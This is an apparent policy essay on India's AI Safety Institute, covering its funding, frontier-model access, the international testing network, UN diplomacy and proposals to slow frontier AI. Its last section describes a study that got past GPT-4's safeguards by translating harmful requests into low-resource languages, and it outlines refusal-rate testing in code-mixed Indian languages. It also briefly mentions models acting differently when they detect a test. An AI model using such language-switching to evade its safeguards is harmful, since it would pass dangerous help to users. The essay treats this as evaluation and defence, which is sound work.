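The projects mostly concern harms that Indians already experience. In December 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024) that it had selected a first group of projects on subjects including machine unlearning, bias, privacy and the auditing of algorithms. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, still described eight responsible AI projects in March 2026. AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI* describes a later group of five. Three of them are tools for detecting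 deepfakes, including one that detects fake voices in real time and one that also looks for forged signatures. A fourth project examines gender bias in language models that advise farmers.

The fifth project, Anvil, is the closest to frontier safety work. A company and the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Dharwad are building it to probe language models and other generative AI for weaknesses. An Indian bank could use it to find flaws in its own chatbot before criminals do, but people would still have to decide which dangers to look for and judge the results.

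The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of a frontier model. On 1 October 2026, twenty months after Vaishnaw's announcement, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) still called for India to set up such an institute. The institute formally exists and funds research, so the headline overstates the case if taken literally. But it is reasonable if a safety institute means a body that tests models for dangerous capabilities and develops ways to measure them.

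Money is part of the explanation. The government does not seem to publish a separate budget for the institute, whose projects come under the IndiaAI Mission's "safe and trusted" pillar. It allotted that pillar about 20 crore rupees (a little over 2 million dollars), or 0.2 per cent of the mission's five-year budget. Britain's institute has had around 66 million pounds a year. Salaries are lower in India, but not nearly low enough to make up the difference.

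The mission has also spent less than planned. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government budgeted 2,000 crore rupees for it in 2025–26, cut that to 800 crore during the year and set aside 1,000 crore for 2026–27. The mission could therefore pay for a serious testing team without a larger total budget, though experienced evaluators would probably be harder to find than the money.

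### Access to frontier models

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, gets early access to frontier models through voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. No British statute required the companies to cooperate, but they received expert testing in return and had reasons to stay on good terms with two governments that might regulate them.

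India can therefore ask for similar access without waiting for its planned AI law. A law would help if a company refused, but India would also need people who know what to do with the model.

India has been outside the main arrangements for government testing from the beginning. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. At the same summit, ten countries and the EU discussed testing with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list India among them. In Seoul, India joined the ministers' statement, but the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists only the same ten countries and the EU. *Safety Testing* and the *Statement of Intent* both came out of smaller meetings of leaders, so the hosts may not have invited India.

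The cybersecurity agency CERT-In has made more progress than the safety institute. In July 2026, India sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for selected organisations. S. Krishnan was "talking with American counterparts", according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), so India was dealing with the US government as well as Anthropic. CERT-In had access by early November, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

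Ministry sources said CERT-In would move slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". It planned to use limited data in an isolated environment and to widen the tests if early results were useful. This caution makes sense when the software being examined may run a power grid or a payment system and the findings would help an attacker.

CERT-In will mainly use Mythos to test Indian software, whereas Britain's institute tests the models themselves. A security team that asks Mythos to find a flaw in a tax portal will learn something about the model's abilities, but it may not learn whether someone can remove the model's safeguards or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. CERT-In also received access about seven months after Anthropic introduced the model, which was too late to influence its release but still in time to help defend Indian systems.

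The arrangement could still lead India into model testing. CERT-In has a legal mandate, staff who respond to cyberattacks every day and now a working relationship with a frontier developer. The safety institute has academic contacts and a broader remit. If the two worked together, India could start by evaluating models' hacking ability, where it already has expertise, before trying to assess biological risks or loss of control.

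### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that test AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. It still listed ten members when it changed its name in December 2025, and India does not appear to have joined since.

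By joining the Network, India could influence test methods before other governments and companies settle on them. Members run the same tests on the same models and compare results, which helps a new institute learn quickly. A joint exercise in 2025 covered ten languages, including Telugu, without India's participation. Indian researchers could have added languages, checked translations and explained which requests were dangerous in India.

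Supporters of the Indian institute hoped it would also represent poorer countries. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued in 2024 that it could be the first in the Global South and a bridge between developed and developing nations. Kenya took a seat in the Network before India had announced an institute, so India would not be the first developing country to join. India could still bring far more AI researchers, users and languages than Kenya can.

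India has respectable reasons to stay out. The Network is a small group of mostly rich countries, nearly all of them American allies, and China is not a member. India has traditionally preferred forums in which every country has a seat, and it may not want to endorse tests that rich countries could later use to keep Indian products out of their markets. Membership would also take skilled people away from domestic work, and the institute has done little of that so far. Nor would joining give India access to unreleased models, because developers arrange that access with each government separately.

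The reasons for joining seem stronger. Members do not have to adopt one another's laws, and the Network's new name suggests a technical group more than a political bloc. If foreign tests could become trade barriers, India would gain more from helping to write them than from objecting afterwards. The main difficulty is probably that India would need a team able to contribute to joint tests. It could first take part in one exercise on Indian languages and decide about membership later.

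### The United Nations and the leading AI countries

India's diplomats prefer the United Nations as a forum for AI governance. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 7 July 2026, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, called the UN the world's foremost platform for building consensus. He said developing countries must close "glaring capacity gaps" before they can participate meaningfully in AI governance, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, adds that he wanted more support for these countries.

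He also said the New Delhi summit had reflected the principles of preserving human oversight, upholding human rights and preventing misuse. None of the three appears in the Declaration that the 92 endorsers agreed to, though they may have come up in speeches or side documents.

In September, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, made a similar argument about inequality. He chaired a meeting of developing countries in New York during the General Assembly and said that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). This is a fair concern for countries that cannot afford computing power or the newest models, but it is mainly about who benefits from AI and does not address how developers should handle dangerous capabilities.

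The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 members the General Assembly confirmed in February 2026. The panel could help countries without a testing institute understand what frontier models can do, but it has no power to inspect the models. The Global Dialogue cannot bind companies.

India is more protective of its freedom of action on military AI. In October 2026 it told the UN that it was developing safeguards for AI in defence through an evaluation framework, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). India would design and apply these safeguards itself. In December 2023 it was one of only four countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, partly because it wanted to keep the subject in an existing treaty forum that works by consensus.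 Its support for the UN therefore does not mean it would accept binding UN rules.

On 23 October, Vaishnaw called for shared evaluation principles, EconoTimes reported. He addressed the call only to the three or four leading AI countries, which made it quite different from what his colleague had supported in Geneva. He probably meant to include India, which placed third, behind the United States and China, in a 2025 Stanford University ranking. That ranking measures talent, research and investment as well as models, so India can do well in it without a frontier developer.

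If the United States and China agreed on how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, developers of nearly all frontier models would face the same test. A small group could negotiate this more easily than the International Network, which cannot achieve it without China, or the UN, where talks among nearly two hundred governments would take a long time. India is a plausible host for such talks because it has working relations with both countries, and both endorsed its Declaration.

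But Vaishnaw did not say which dangers the principles should cover, who would run the tests, or what would happen to a model that failed. Most countries would have no say, which is hard to reconcile with India's claim to speak for the Global South. The United States and China would also want to know what India could contribute to the technical work. A proposal for one common test, using a method Indian researchers had already tried, would be harder for them to ignore than a call for principles.

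It is also unclear who would apply the principles inside India. According to Free Press Journal, ministry sources told the news agency PTI in early November that sector regulators should go ahead with their own rules, because "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". The telecom regulator can decide how a mobile operator uses a model, but it is not equipped to find out whether the model could help someone design a pathogen. To apply shared principles for evaluating frontier models, India would need a national body to carry out the evaluations.

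### Proposals to slow frontier development

In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In November he suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

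An official Indian position on these proposals is hard to identify. Press accounts of Vaishnaw's two October speeches do not report him supporting or opposing a slower pace.

Indian industry did respond to a milder American measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and leading technology companies signed this voluntary safety pact on 29 September. In Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026), industry experts argued that instead of replicating the pact, India should have a framework suited to its languages, its scale and an industry that mostly builds applications. They disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough. These were private views, more about safety rules for India than the speed of development elsewhere.

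India has reasons both to support and to oppose a slowdown in frontier AI development. A slowdown would give its regulators time to prepare and its developers a chance to catch up. It would also help CERT-In, which has to repair public systems before attackers get tools as good as Mythos. But Indian companies want the newest models, and the Indian government, which has just complained about sudden cut-offs, may suspect that a pause arranged in Washington would become another way to restrict access. India would probably also resist any agreement that limited its own developers, who are far from the frontier. A threshold based on computing power would address that objection, since it would exempt nearly all of them for now.

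An international slowdown in AI development would eventually need India's cooperation. If American companies agreed to limit very large training runs, other governments would want to know that nobody was carrying them out in rented data centres abroad. India could help by writing a new rule that requires its data centres to report such runs, especially if inspectors could check power use and chip records. This would contribute more than endorsing a slowdown in general terms.

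### Tests in Indian languages

India's clearest opportunity to contribute to frontier safety is in testing whether safeguards work across its languages. In 2023 three researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. By trying several languages for each request, they got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. Developers have much improved their safeguards since then, and Hindi was much safer than Zulu even in that experiment. But many Indian languages have far less text online than Hindi. Indians also often mix languages and write them in Latin letters, so a safeguard that works in standard Hindi may not work on messages written this way.

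A basic test would not need special access. Suppose researchers put 500 harmful requests to a model in English and the same 500 in a mixture of Hindi and English. It refuses 98 per cent of the English requests and 94 per cent of the mixed ones. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance would typically move it, is

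√(0.98 × 0.02 / 500 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 500) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points. The gap of 4 points is more than three times as large, so it is unlikely to be an accident. With only 100 requests in each set, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the same gap could easily be chance.

Covering all 22 languages in the constitution's Eighth Schedule would produce 11,000 answers per model. If a fluent speaker needed five minutes to judge each one, the work would take about 900 hours, or roughly two weeks for a team of twelve. The institute could afford this even on its small budget. Companies would have to agree not to close the testers' accounts for sending so many dangerous requests, and the testers would have to keep successful attacks private until the developer fixed them.

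Testers need to judge how useful a model's harmful answers are, as well as count its refusals. An unusable answer in Assamese to a question about explosives is a smaller problem than a clear and correct one. Telling them apart takes people who know both the language and the chemistry. India has many such people, while the British and American institutes would struggle to find them for most Indian languages.

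Such tests would not show whether a new model had crossed a dangerous threshold. To estimate the most a model can do, evaluators often need a version without its usual safeguards, time to test it before release, and specialists in weapons or computer security who can keep secrets. They may also need to study how the developer trained the model. The Indian institute has no known agreement with a frontier developer for this kind of access, so for now Indian evaluators would generally be able to test a frontier model only after its release. Reliable language tests would give developers a reason to offer such an agreement.
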